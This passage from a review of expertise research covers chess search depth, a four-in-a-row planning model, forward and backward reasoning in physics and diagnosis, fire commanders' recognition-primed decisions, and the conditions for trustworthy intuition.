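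Studies that included weaker players did find a difference. In 1981 Charness tested players rated from 1284 to 2004 and found that their average depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 points. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave 48 Swiss players up to half an hour with one of de Groot's positions. The masters looked 5.0 plies ahead on average, and the weakest group, Class B players, looked 2.9. These groups were 618 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 97 percent, yet the masters looked only about two plies further ahead.

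The masters didn't examine more positions than the experts or Class A players, and they considered fewer first moves. A Class A player followed the longest single line, 23 plies. Gobet suggests he couldn't judge the positions he was imagining and so kept going until he reached an endgame simple enough to understand.

The results were erratic among the strongest players. Saariluoma gave players up to ten minutes for tactical positions. Players rated around 2200 examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23 and looked less far ahead. Charness followed one Canadian player for nine years, as the player's rating rose from 1600 to 2300, and found no significant increase in search depth. Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's study with 22 players. Grandmasters and international masters searched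 faster than the others, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

The difficulty of the positions probably explains much of this disagreement. In the position that Gobet used, a player with enough knowledge could establish that White was winning without looking more than nine plies ahead in any line. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used very complex positions and found that stronger players searched faster and deeper. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier research. When players had at most ten seconds per move, they behaved much as pattern-recognition theories predict. The earlier studies therefore measured how much search their positions required, which may be far less than a master can do.

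Players who think aloud may also leave out part of their search. When Saariluoma and Hohlfeld examined what players said about strategic positions, about 12 percent of the moves were ones the players had skipped for one side. If strong players tend not to mention replies that seem obvious to them, their search will look shallower than it is.

### A game small enough to model

Researchers can also infer depth from the moves people play, but they need a model that predicts individual players' choices, and such a model has been very hard to build for chess. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, too many for anyone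 to work through, but a few simple patterns are enough to judge a position roughly.

Their model begins with a quick evaluation. In simplified form:

value of a position = sum over patterns of weight × (own count − opponent's count)

The patterns are two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap between them, three in a row and four in a row. Each pattern has a weight that serves as a cached value, and pieces near the centre earn a bonus. For example, if a pair is worth 1 and a three is worth 4, a player with two pairs and a three, facing an opponent with three pairs, has a position worth 2 + 4 − 3 = 3.

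The model then refines this estimate by search. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, with values of 2.3 and 1.8. The model examines the better one and finds three replies for White, which would leave Black with 0.3, 4.8 or 5.2. White will choose the reply that is worst for Black, so the first move is now worth only 0.3, and the model turns to the second. It always extends the line that currently looks best for both sides, so it spends little effort on bad ones.

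Two further features make the model err as people do. It prunes, or discards, any move whose quick value falls too far below the best one, so it can miss a winning line that starts with an unpromising move. It also simulates lapses of attention. Before each move, it randomly picks some of the patterns on the board to ignore throughout the search, so it can overlook an obvious three in a row.

For each person, van Opheusden and colleagues searched for the settings that made the model most likely to play that person's moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the search tree that the model builds with those settings. Roughly speaking, someone who regularly falls into traps several plies away behaves like a model with a shallow search, and someone who occasionally misses an immediate threat behaves like one with many lapses.

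The model passed several independent checks. It correctly predicted 41 percent of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it, on a board with up to 36 free squares. It also predicted, less precisely, how long people thought and which squares they looked at. Observers who watched short sequences of play correctly told the model from human players only 55 percent of the time.

The estimated depths, between four and six plies, are higher than players report. One reason is that the model stops searching at random points, often after its choice is settled. A more sensible stopping rule lowers the estimates, but they still rise with skill, so the increase is more trustworthy than the depths themselves.

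### What improved with practice

Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, no more than two days apart. They gained about 90 Elo points, which gives an expected score of 63 percent against their former selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. They also compared the players' stored evaluations with the results of perfect play and found a slight decline in quality, which lowered the players' ratings by about 7 points. These three measures leave about 15 points unexplained. Planning depth rose by about one ply, although the players were moving faster by the end.

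The two main figures are each uncertain by about 11 or 12 points, so the experiment can't show whether planning or attention contributed more. The label "attention" is also debatable. A player who stops overlooking threes in a row has arguably become better at recognizing patterns, and if so, about half the improvement came from recognition.

The stored evaluation may have failed to improve because there was little left to learn. Most adults can guess that three in a row is worth more than two. The researchers also analyzed 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app, each of whom had played at least 100 games. These players too planned more deeply and overlooked less as they gained experience. Their evaluation also improved, but it had started out clearly worse than that of the laboratory players.

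In a separate experiment, players had five, ten or twenty seconds for each move. Their estimated depth rose with the time limit, as it should if the measure reflects how much people calculate, but they didn't play any better. According to the fitted model, they overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead. That explanation comes from the same model that produced the depth estimates, and it isn't clear why extra time should make people less attentive.

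### How stored patterns affect search

In their short reply *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that players of this game search more deeply as they improve, and describe the game as relatively simple. The finding is consistent with chunking theory as Gobet understands it, because Gobet and Simon had already argued, against Holding, that pattern recognition makes search possible.

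Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) describes a simulation in which imagining a move takes two seconds and evaluating a position by general rules takes ten. Leaving aside the time needed to think of each move, a player can imagine a line of five plies and evaluate the result in twenty seconds. A player who recognizes the final position can skip most of the evaluation and could use the time saved to imagine nearly five more plies. The imagined board also fades as the player looks further ahead, and templates, which are large chunks with open slots, compensate for some of this loss. The model predicts that average search depth increases with the number of chunks, but by less and less.

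Stored knowledge can also shorten search, because a player who already knows that an endgame is lost has no reason to continue the line. Gobet suggests that rising players first learn which moves go with which patterns, so they search faster and deeper, and later learn reliable evaluations, so they can stop sooner. This would explain why Saariluoma's two strongest players searched less than his masters, although two players are weak evidence for a general theory.

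Models from outside chess research also combine search with cached values. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a "plan-until-habit" scheme, in which a person looks a few steps ahead and then uses cached values to estimate everything beyond that. On this account, people who search more deeply still rely on cached values.

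Two memory experiments support a link between players' memory for patterns and how far ahead they search. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed four-in-a-row positions for ten seconds each to 19 people who had taken part in the five sessions and 19 who had never played. The trained players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to evaluate positions. The researchers suggest that perceiving these patterns more accurately lets players evaluate more positions per second and so plan further ahead.

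In 1999, Schultetus and Charness repeated Holding and Reynolds's chess experiment with semi-random positions, but also asked players to recall each position after choosing a move. Stronger players again chose better moves despite having no advantage in recall after a brief look. In the later recall test, though, they remembered the positions better than weaker players did. Searching had apparently helped them form new chunks, so search may build chunks as well as benefit from them.

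These experiments show that storage and search improve together, and the proposed mechanisms are plausible. But the experiments don't prove that better storage causes deeper search, since practice could improve each separately. Researchers could test this by teaching some players the patterns without letting them play, and then measuring how far ahead those players look.

In Gobet's Swiss study, ratings accounted for 29 percent of the variance in the quality of the chosen move. After he controlled for his measures of search, ratings still accounted for 18 percent. Something besides the amount and depth of search made the stronger players better, and Gobet thinks pattern recognition was probably part of it.

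### When to look ahead

A strong player may also gain by choosing the right moments to search. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined 12.49 million games from the chess site Lichess. They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much thinking could help in each position:

benefit of thinking = winning chance after the best move from a deep search − winning chance after the move chosen at a glance

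The deep search looked fifteen plies ahead and the glance only one. In one example, the glance selects capturing a pawn with the queen, but the deep search shows that this exposes the king to a rook sacrifice and a forced checkmate. The benefit of thinking is large in that position and zero wherever both methods choose the same move.

Players thought longer when thinking had more benefit. In ten-minute games, they spent on average about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when thinking could add 40 percentage points to their chance of winning than when it could add nothing. This relationship was stronger among better players under all eleven time limits, but Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. For players of all strengths, the correlation between thinking time and benefit was mostly between about 0.1 and 0.2.

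Players can't know the benefit of thinking before they have thought, so Russek and colleagues also estimated how uncertain each position would look at first, based on how close in value the leading moves seemed and how much a deeper search might change those values. This estimate predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit of thinking did. Players thought longer in uncertain positions even when their most obvious move was the best. The study doesn't establish how they detect uncertainty, but they must do it quickly, so stored knowledge may well be involved.

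Results from two recurring online positions seem at first to conflict with this. Kuperwajs and colleagues found that in the position where thinking could help, mainly weaker players took longer when the clock allowed it. But both studies measure the benefit of thinking as the improvement over Stockfish's first choice, so a strong player whose own first choice is already good has less to gain than this figure implies. In the position where thinking gained nothing, stronger players also spent less time, which fits the idea that they are better at saving effort.

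### From a hundred games to a career

Players in the four-in-a-row experiments improved by about 90 points over a few hours of learning. The gap between a strong amateur and Kasparov is more than nine times as wide, and chess players take years to improve that much. Planning depth may explain much of a beginner's improvement but little of a grandmaster's. In their 2026 review, Kuperwajs and colleagues describe one proposal that search explains the rise from novice to expert, and pattern recognition the step from expert to grandmaster. They conclude that there is still no detailed theory of how people plan in chess, so the proposal remains open.

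Stored knowledge also has little room to matter in this game. The model of how people play it needs only a few easily discovered features, whereas chess has many that players learn only through long experience or instruction. Van Opheusden and colleagues speculate that expert knowledge of such features contributes to skill in chess and Go. Their study is therefore strong evidence that people can learn to look further ahead, but weak evidence that stored knowledge matters little in skills that take decades to acquire.

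Players of a new game haven't had time to build up knowledge of its opening moves. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a database of established openings and recorded when a player first departed from them. Stronger players followed the known moves for longer, and Chassy and Gobet estimate that masters have memorized about 100,000 opening moves. They call this knowledge "compiled search" because many people worked out the moves over decades and a player can now learn them without repeating the analysis. A master's opening moves can therefore reflect a great deal of looking ahead that other people did almost entirely. Analysts also keep reassessing these openings, so a player who memorized one years ago may be relying on an outdated judgment.

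## Experts who work forward and novices who work backward

A chess player rarely works backward from checkmate, because for most of the game it is too far away. But a textbook physics problem names the quantity to find, so a student can work backward from that quantity or forward from the given numbers. Researchers can tell which way people are working by listening to them think aloud. From this they can infer something about what people have stored and how much they deliberate, but not how readily they would drop a method that had stopped working.

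### One problem, two directions

Means-ends analysis means working backward from the goal by choosing steps that shrink the gap to it. Suppose a block starts from rest at the top of a frictionless slope 5 metres long, tilted at 30 degrees, and we want to find its speed at the bottom.

A novice starts with the unknown speed, v, and looks for an equation that contains it. One candidate is v = at (speed equals acceleration times time), but the problem gives neither a nor t. Another is v² = 2ax, where x is the distance travelled. Only a is missing here, so the novice tries to find a. Newton's second law, F = ma, contains a, but now the novice needs the force. Gravity pulls the block along the slope with a force of mg sin 30°, where m is the mass and g is 9.8 m/s². The mass cancels, which leaves a = 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9 m/s². The novice can then return to v² = 2ax and get v² = 2 × 4.9 × 5 = 49, so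 v = 7 m/s.

An expert recognizes a frictionless slope and immediately computes the acceleration, 4.9 m/s². The block starts from rest and travels 5 metres, so its speed at the bottom is √(2 × 4.9 × 5) = 7 m/s. The expert uses the same equations as the novice in the opposite order, so the speed appears only in the last line.

Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981) remark in *Expertise in Problem Solving* that the novice's strategy of working backward looks more sophisticated than the expert's, since every step serves the goal. One explanation they offer for why experts work forward is that experts already know straightforward calculation from the given numbers will reach the answer.

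### Recordings and computer models

Simon and Simon (1978), in *Individual differences in solving physics problems*, recorded one expert and one novice thinking aloud while solving simple problems about motion in a straight line. The expert worked forward and was about four times as fast as the novice, who worked backward. The expert often stated a result without mentioning the formula, while the novice stated the formula, rearranged it and then put in the numbers. The novice also made about five remarks per problem about how the work was going, such as noticing an error or announcing a plan, compared with the expert's one.

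Simon and Simon then wrote two small computer programs that reproduced the order in which these two people chose their equations. Both programs contained basically the same equations but differed in what triggered each one. The expert program chose an equation when the problem supplied all but one of the equation's quantities, and the novice program chose an equation when it contained the quantity to be found. So working forward may depend on linking the same laws to different cues, and not necessarily on knowing more physics. But because the recordings covered only one expert and one novice, the difference could reflect personal style instead of expertise.

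Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980), in *Models of competence in solving physics problems*, extended this approach to problems about forces and energy. Their two programs differ in how they select a principle and how automatically they apply it. The novice program picks an equation, connects its symbols to the problem and uses it in separate steps, whereas the expert program does all of this in one step. When several equations would fit, the expert program chooses by the type of situation. One of its rules, a very small schema, is to use a known acceleration and time to compute the distance if an object falls or rolls from rest, and the speed otherwise.

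### How practice might reverse the direction

In 1981 Jill Larkin built a program that at first solved problems by working backward. Each time it used an equation successfully, it stored a new rule. For example, if its goal was to find the acceleration and it did so from the starting speed, the final speed and the time, it would from then on calculate the acceleration immediately whenever a problem supplied those three quantities. The original step depended on the goal of finding the acceleration, but the stored rule did not. As the program stored more of these rules, it came to work forward like the expert.

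The program shows clearly how a goal could drop out of a skill, but it isn't evidence that this happens in people. Chi, Glaser and Rees point out that it learns each rule from a single success, which is unrealistic, and that it can't merge several equations into one step, as experts often do.

John Sweller's *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) suggests that people would learn much less easily than this. Halfway through the slope problem, the novice has to remember that the goal is the speed, that v² = 2ax still requires an acceleration, and that finding the acceleration requires a force. Sweller argued that means-ends analysis leaves too little mental capacity for acquiring a schema. A student may get the right answer, 7 m/s, without noticing that every frictionless slope gives an acceleration of g times the sine of its angle. If Sweller is right, solving problems backward is a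 poor way of learning to solve them forward, though a student with no schema has few other ways to solve them.

### Sorting problems without solving them

The models of the novice and the expert mostly start once someone is choosing equations, so they leave out how the expert recognizes the type of problem. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser studied this in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981). They asked eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them.

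The undergraduates mostly grouped the problems by what they were about. All eight put together two problems about rotating disks, and seven put together two about blocks on slopes. The PhD students mostly grouped the problems by physical law. Six of the eight paired two problems that looked quite different but could both be solved by conservation of energy. The block on the frictionless slope, which an undergraduate would probably have filed under "inclined planes," can be solved the same way. It descends 2.5 metres, and setting the potential energy it loses equal to the kinetic energy it gains gives a speed of √(2 × 9.8 × 2.5), again 7 m/s.

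The experts were slower on the first sort, taking about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates. Both groups took about 12 seconds per problem on the second sort. Finding the law behind an unfamiliar wording apparently takes some work, even for people who know the law well.

For a second test, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the governing law varied separately. They report the results as individual cases. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted entirely by appearances and labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because their wording mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A professor's groups matched the researchers' analysis on all but one of the 20 problems, but he had already spent considerable time thinking about how to solve them.

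Two experts and two novices also described what they knew about problems of various types. For slopes, the experts said which conditions called for which methods, such as when to use Newton's second law. The novices listed the relevant features, including the angle, the mass and the friction, but gave no explicit method. In a related comparison, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, and the two groups chose largely the same words. So the novices seem to have noticed most of what the experts noticed, but it didn't lead them to a method.

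Chi and colleagues also describe an expert who read problems in segments and, on average, named a possible principle after about a fifth of the text. She used the rest to check it. When one problem described a block dropped onto a spring, she thought of conservation of energy, then looked for a clear beginning and end and for any friction that would rule out the method.

Later studies found a less sharp contrast between experts and novices. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mostly on principles to judge whether two problems had similar solutions, but surface resemblance clearly made their judgments worse. Novices relied mostly on surface features but could also use principles. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave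 a sorting task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and got different results from the 1981 study. Expertise seems to vary widely among beginners, and a sample of eight could easily miss that variation.

### Forward reasoning in diagnosis

A doctor reasons forward by going from findings to a disease, and backward by starting with a suspected disease and checking whether the findings fit. In 1986 Patel and Groen asked seven cardiologists to explain a written case of endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. Those who diagnosed it correctly gave explanations that ran purely forward from the findings in the text. Those who got it wrong tended to mix the two directions, and some of their reasoning was irrelevant to the case.

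All seven were specialists in the right field, so the direction of their reasoning was associated with diagnosing this case correctly, not with their level of expertise. The correct diagnosis may have led to the forward reasoning. A doctor who has recognized the disease can lay out the findings in a neat forward order, whereas one who hasn't has to try out guesses. People's explanations of a case may also be tidier than the thinking that led to the diagnosis.

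Studies from the 1970s had pointed the other way. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes how researchers watched physicians and students think aloud with standardized patients (people trained to portray an illness), and found that both groups formed a few hypotheses early and then gathered information to test them. The physicians did better because their hypotheses were better, and doing well on one case didn't predict doing well on another. This looks like recognition followed by working backward, much as a strong chess player thinks of a promising move and then checks it.

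Testing hypotheses doesn't seem to hold experienced doctors back either. In a study of kidney specialists, *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, researchers told doctors to test hypotheses on some cases and to use a diagnostic scheme, a structured route from the findings to a diagnosis, on others. Trainees did much better with the scheme. The experienced doctors' results with the two methods were not reliably different, but they didn't produce a scheme in 70 percent of the cases where the researchers asked for one. The trainees almost always produced one. The experienced doctors may not have needed to spell out the steps, or may have found it hard to do so.

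### Novices who work forward and experts who work backward

In 1992 Priest and Lindsay compared novices with experts on mechanics problems and reported that the novices also worked mainly forward. Their result casts serious doubt on the claim that novices work backward, which was based largely on one expert and one novice.

Researchers may disagree partly because they are counting different things. Larkin and colleagues' novice program chooses its equations backward, from the unknown to the given numbers, but then solves them forward. It therefore appears to work forward if a researcher looks at the order of the calculations, and backward if they look at the choice of equations. Textbook problems also supply few numbers, most of which matter, so a student who calculates whatever the numbers allow may reach the answer without a plan. In the slope problem, this would soon produce the height,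 the acceleration and the speed. Forward working is therefore weak evidence of a schema unless the problem allows many irrelevant calculations.

Experts also work backward, especially when problems get harder. Chi, Glaser and Rees cite a 1977 study by Larkin in which experts switched from simple forward working to means-ends analysis and planning on harder problems. Similarly, *Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum* reports that medical experts go back to slower, analytical methods outside their own field.

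Chi, Glaser and Rees recorded this themselves when they gave five college-level problems to two physics professors and two first-year students with A grades. In one problem, a block that slides down a rough slope at constant speed gets a push back up, and the question is how far it goes before stopping. One professor said, "I'm sort of fishing here for a minute," and then wrote down the equation that links speed, acceleration and distance. He said he didn't know the acceleration but that it wasn't hard to find, and then found it. He had long experience of teaching introductory physics, yet he took the novice's route through the slope problem. One of the students used the same equation at the same point.

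The two groups were hard to tell apart in other ways as well. The better student solved four and a half of the five problems, at about the same speed as the professors, while the other student solved only one. Neither the number of equations nor the number of diagrams distinguished professors from students. The problems were harder than the ones Simon and Simon had used, because people had to work out the forces before they could use any equations. Four people are too few to settle much, but their recordings suggest that experts and novices differ most in working forward or backward when the problems are routine for the expert.

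### What happens to the goal

An expert who works forward still needs to know the goal. Some of Chi, Feltovich and Glaser's 20 problems described the same situation but asked different questions that required different laws, so a physicist had to read the question to sort them correctly. On familiar problems, the expert seems to use the goal once, to recognize the type of problem, and then follow the steps in a schema. The novice has no such schema and has to consult the goal, or some substitute for it, before nearly every step.

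The saving comes with a risk, because a step that no longer depends on the goal can be useless without seeming so. The professor who went fishing for an equation spent a long time on another problem because he calculated a value he didn't need. Once he realized the problem was simpler than he had thought, he solved it in about a minute and twenty seconds. His recording doesn't show whether habit or a misreading caused the mistake, but he could still compare his work with the goal, and he dropped the unnecessary step.

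This evidence suggests that experts can use a schema in place of means-ends reasoning on familiar problems without losing the ability to reason that way. The physicist who computes the acceleration first doesn't have to work out why it is useful, but she still stops once she has the speed the problem asks for. Keeping track of the goal is easy in a physics problem, because the goal is written down and the problem takes only minutes. A person whose goal is vaguer, or years away, gets fewer reminders of what a familiar step was for.

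## Interviews with firefighters about real decisions

A fire commander has no written question to go back to, and the goal may change within minutes from putting out the fire to getting people out of the building. In 1985 the US Army Research Institute funded a study of fire commanders to learn how experienced people decide under this kind of pressure. The study measured whether commanders compared options, which is one part of deliberation. It didn't measure how much they had stored or how readily they dropped a stored judgment, though in a few of their stories a commander does drop one.

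### Twenty-six officers and 156 decisions

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years of experience. Each described one or more incidents, mostly from the past year, that had been unusual or difficult to command. The 32 incidents were 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

Each interview took about two hours. The officer told the whole story, and the interviewers then went back over it to build a timeline and find the decision points, the moments when the officer could have done something else. This took persistence, because the officers seldom thought they had chosen anything. In his 1995 talk *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein recalled a firefighter who insisted that he never made decisions. The man had taken his hoses inside a burning house instead of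 spraying it from the street. When Klein asked why, he said that spraying from outside would obviously have driven the fire deeper into the house.

When officers could think of no alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have done, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. Any moment with at least two options counted as a decision point, however little thought the officer had given it. The researchers then sorted the 156 decision points by how the officer had handled them. One fire, at an oil pumping station, was so unusual that they also counted it separately.

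| How the officer decided | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized a familiar type of case | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Officers compared options at under 12 percent of the decision points and recognized a typical case at over 80 percent. About 78 percent of the decisions took less than a minute. When officers did compare, they usually considered a single factor, such as safety or time. One officer, who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned down, chose to bring in a ladder rather than use what remained of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

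The commanders at the pumping-station fire had never seen anything like it. An oil tank had ruptured in the middle of winter, the flames were over 50 feet high, and the site had no water. Firefighters from six small towns argued for two days over what to do and spent the third planning. They contained the fire after a week, largely because consultants with experience of such fires saw immediately what was needed. Officers compared options at 36 percent of the decision points there and at 7 percent elsewhere. Part of that difference may be due to group discussion, since the officers at the pumping station made most of their decisions together.

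### The recognition-primed decision model

The researchers used these accounts to build the recognition-primed decision model, which Klein (1993) describes in more detail in *Decision Making in Action*. In this model, a commander first recognizes the situation as a familiar type. The commander then knows which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people typically do. Together these make up a schema.

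In the simplest case, the commander takes the typical action immediately. If there is time to check it, the commander first imagines carrying it out in this particular place and looks for anything that could go wrong. If it seems workable, the crew goes ahead. If there is a problem, the commander tries to adjust the plan, and if no adjustment works, rejects it and imagines the next most typical action. The commander takes the first option that seems good enough and doesn't look for the best one.

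One commander in the 1988 study arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the metal supports of a sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The standard harness fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and he thought attaching it from behind would strain her back. The usual alternative, a strap, also fastened from the front. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which has one buckle and is easy to attach from behind. He ordered it after less than a minute of thought.

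His experience supplied the options, but he worked out what each one would lead to and rejected the standard ones because of what he foresaw. The model therefore combines recall with recomputation.

The rescue also shows the limits of this check. The commander had foreseen the problems with the harness and the strap, but he overlooked that the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. The woman slipped through it. Luckily, a second crew had raised a ladder below and caught her. The commander realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Imagining an action can show whether it will work, but it doesn't show whether a better one exists. A stored action that is no longer the best would therefore pass the check as long as it still worked.

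It isn't clear how often commanders imagine an action before taking it. In a later survey of this research, Klein says the simplest case, in which they don't, is probably also the most common. The 1988 study describes imagining the action as a common strategy but doesn't count how often commanders did this. Its main result, that commanders seldom compared options, doesn't show how often they thought about consequences.

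The model also describes how a commander might drop a stored judgment. Recognizing a situation creates expectations, and the commander has reason to think again if events contradict them. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's small effect didn't fit the usual pattern.

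They also mention that commanders are so intent on putting fires out that they tend to keep trying after they should have given up. At a fire that threatened a whole downtown block, the commander decided to sacrifice several buildings and stop the fire at the alleys, while a subordinate wanted to go on fighting the original fire. These stories show that experienced people sometimes give up a goal and sometimes keep pursuing it, but not how often.

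### What the interviews leave uncertain

The officers described incidents from memory, four of them more than five years old, and they had picked striking ones. The researchers argue that difficult incidents should, if anything, involve more deliberation than ordinary ones. Their questions also pressed officers for reasons and comparisons first. The researchers had expected commanders to compare two options, a hypothesis they considered radical but which proved too cautious. It is therefore unlikely that officers denied comparing options just to please them.

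Forgetting is a more serious problem, because an officer who considers an alternative for two seconds and dismisses it may not remember it a month later. Klein concedes that commanders may have compared options unconsciously or reported their thinking unreliably, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that they compared options. That seems too convenient, since the claim that commanders rarely compare options needs evidence too. His better argument is that people probably can't analyze options systematically in less than a minute. So commanders probably didn't rate several options on several criteria, but they could have compared two, such as the staircase and the ladder, in seconds.

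The percentages also depend on how many trivial decisions the researchers counted, and Klein later wrote that the study had included some. If the researchers had left out 60 of the 127 recognized cases as trivial, the share of decisions involving comparison would have been 19 percent instead of 12.

The people who coded the interviews also developed the model. Colleagues reviewed each account, but the researchers didn't formally test whether independent coders would agree. They also didn't study whether the decisions were good or compare the experts with novices. They say that the interviews served to generate hypotheses and that they don't present the data as firm evidence for the model.

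### Novices, engineers and helmet cameras

Klein's 1993 chapter reports further studies that used a stricter rule, under which coders classified a decision as analytical if the person showed any sign of comparing two options, even briefly. In one of these studies, two coders agreed on 87 to 94 percent of cases. A second study of fire commanders left out routine decisions and included novices. Experts relied on recognition at 58 percent of 48 decision points, and novices at 46 percent of 33. With so few decisions, a gap of 12 points could easily be due to chance.

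Teams fighting wildfires made 51 percent of their decisions by recognition, and tank cadets in their first ten days of training made 42 percent that way. Experienced design engineers did so for 60 percent of their decisions even though they were under no time pressure, so haste can't be the only reason people decide without comparing options. In another study, naval officers handling possible air attacks compared options less than 5 percent of the time.

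Klein concludes that less experienced people analyze more. The figures somewhat support this, but if novices also rely on recognition for nearly half their decisions, recognition alone can't be what makes someone an expert. Experts presumably recognize more useful things. These studies didn't test that, although Klein's chess experiment did grade the first moves players thought of. In his 1995 talk, Klein described 25 decisions labelled as poor. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause. In a few cases, the person had all the necessary information but explained away each warning sign.

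To avoid relying on memory alone, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) analyzed helmet-camera footage of British commanders at 33 real incidents. The commanders were more likely to go straight from assessing the situation to acting than to make a plan first, even at the start of an incident. This agrees with the interviews, but commanders may have planned without saying so.

Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015), in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue Environments*, then tried to change this pattern. In about an hour, they taught experienced commanders to ask themselves before acting why they were doing it, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits justified the risks. In virtual reality, in staged incidents and at a real fire in a test building, these commanders were more likely to make explicit plans than commanders with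 standard training. So their experience hadn't made them unable to plan, although the training may only have taught them to voice plans they would have made anyway.

Another British experiment tested whether commanders would depart from standard procedure when there was good reason. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, gave 43 experienced commanders two simulated incidents. In one, five children had fallen into a sinkhole, and official guidance allowed commanders to depart from procedure to save lives. In the other, a fire in a high-rise flat posed little danger, and commanders should have followed procedure.

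Only 10 of the 43 departed from procedure at the sinkhole, compared with 23 at the flat fire. Commanders of higher rank did no better, though only 11 took part. The sinkhole was also more stressful, and Butler and colleagues had predicted from laboratory research that stress would make people cling to rules. But departing from procedure at the sinkhole meant sending firefighters down without the proper equipment, while at the flat fire it meant sending in one crew instead of two. The results could therefore reflect reasonable caution about the sinkhole as well as rigidity under stress.

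### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgments turned out to be wrong. In 2009, after several years of discussion, he and Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, which reports that, to their surprise, they mostly agreed. They accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, and they conclude that it deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the person has learned those cues through prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback.

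Nurses in neonatal intensive care could sometimes tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found that the nurses were using real signs, some of which weren't in the medical literature. Stock prices don't meet the first condition, a regular environment, because if public information reliably predicted a price, the price would already reflect it. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where a skilled player loses many hands but makes better bets than an unskilled one.

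Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often felt that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

Kahneman and Klein agree that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because it often depends on how well the available information fits together, even when that information is bad. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how they would do. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Experts may notice that a situation is strange, as the officer in the quiet house did, but they are much worse at telling which of their own intuitions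 to trust. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the person's opportunity to learn it.

They consider firefighting a fairly regular environment, so experienced commanders' intuitions should usually be good. Still, a commander sees only the results of the action taken. Someone who always attacks a certain kind of fire in the same way may learn that this works without ever learning that another way works better. The two conditions also concern how a person learned a judgment, so a judgment can meet both and later become wrong. If new building materials make fires spread differently, for example, a commander's old judgment may no longer hold, but the commander may feel just as sure of it.

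## Practice experiments on automatic skill and habit

An interviewer can't make a fire commander's judgments go out of date, or know how often the commander has practised each one. In the laboratory, psychologists can train beginners, count every practice trial, and then change the task or remove its reward. The skills they teach are much simpler than firefighting, but these experiments offer the most direct evidence on how readily people drop what they have stored.

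### Searching for letters

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, gave people up to four target characters to look for, then flashed twenty frames in quick succession, each showing up to four characters. People had to say whether any target had appeared among the other characters, called distractors. In consistent practice, targets and distractors never swapped roles, so someone looking for digits among consonants could treat every digit as a target. In varied practice, the roles changed from trial to trial, so a person might look for J on one trial and have to ignore it on the next.

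With varied practice, people did much worse as the number of characters grew, as if they were comparing them one at a time. With consistent practice, the number hardly mattered, and people did better in the hardest condition than they did in the easiest condition with varied practice. Shiffrin and Schneider called the slow process controlled search and the fast one automatic detection.

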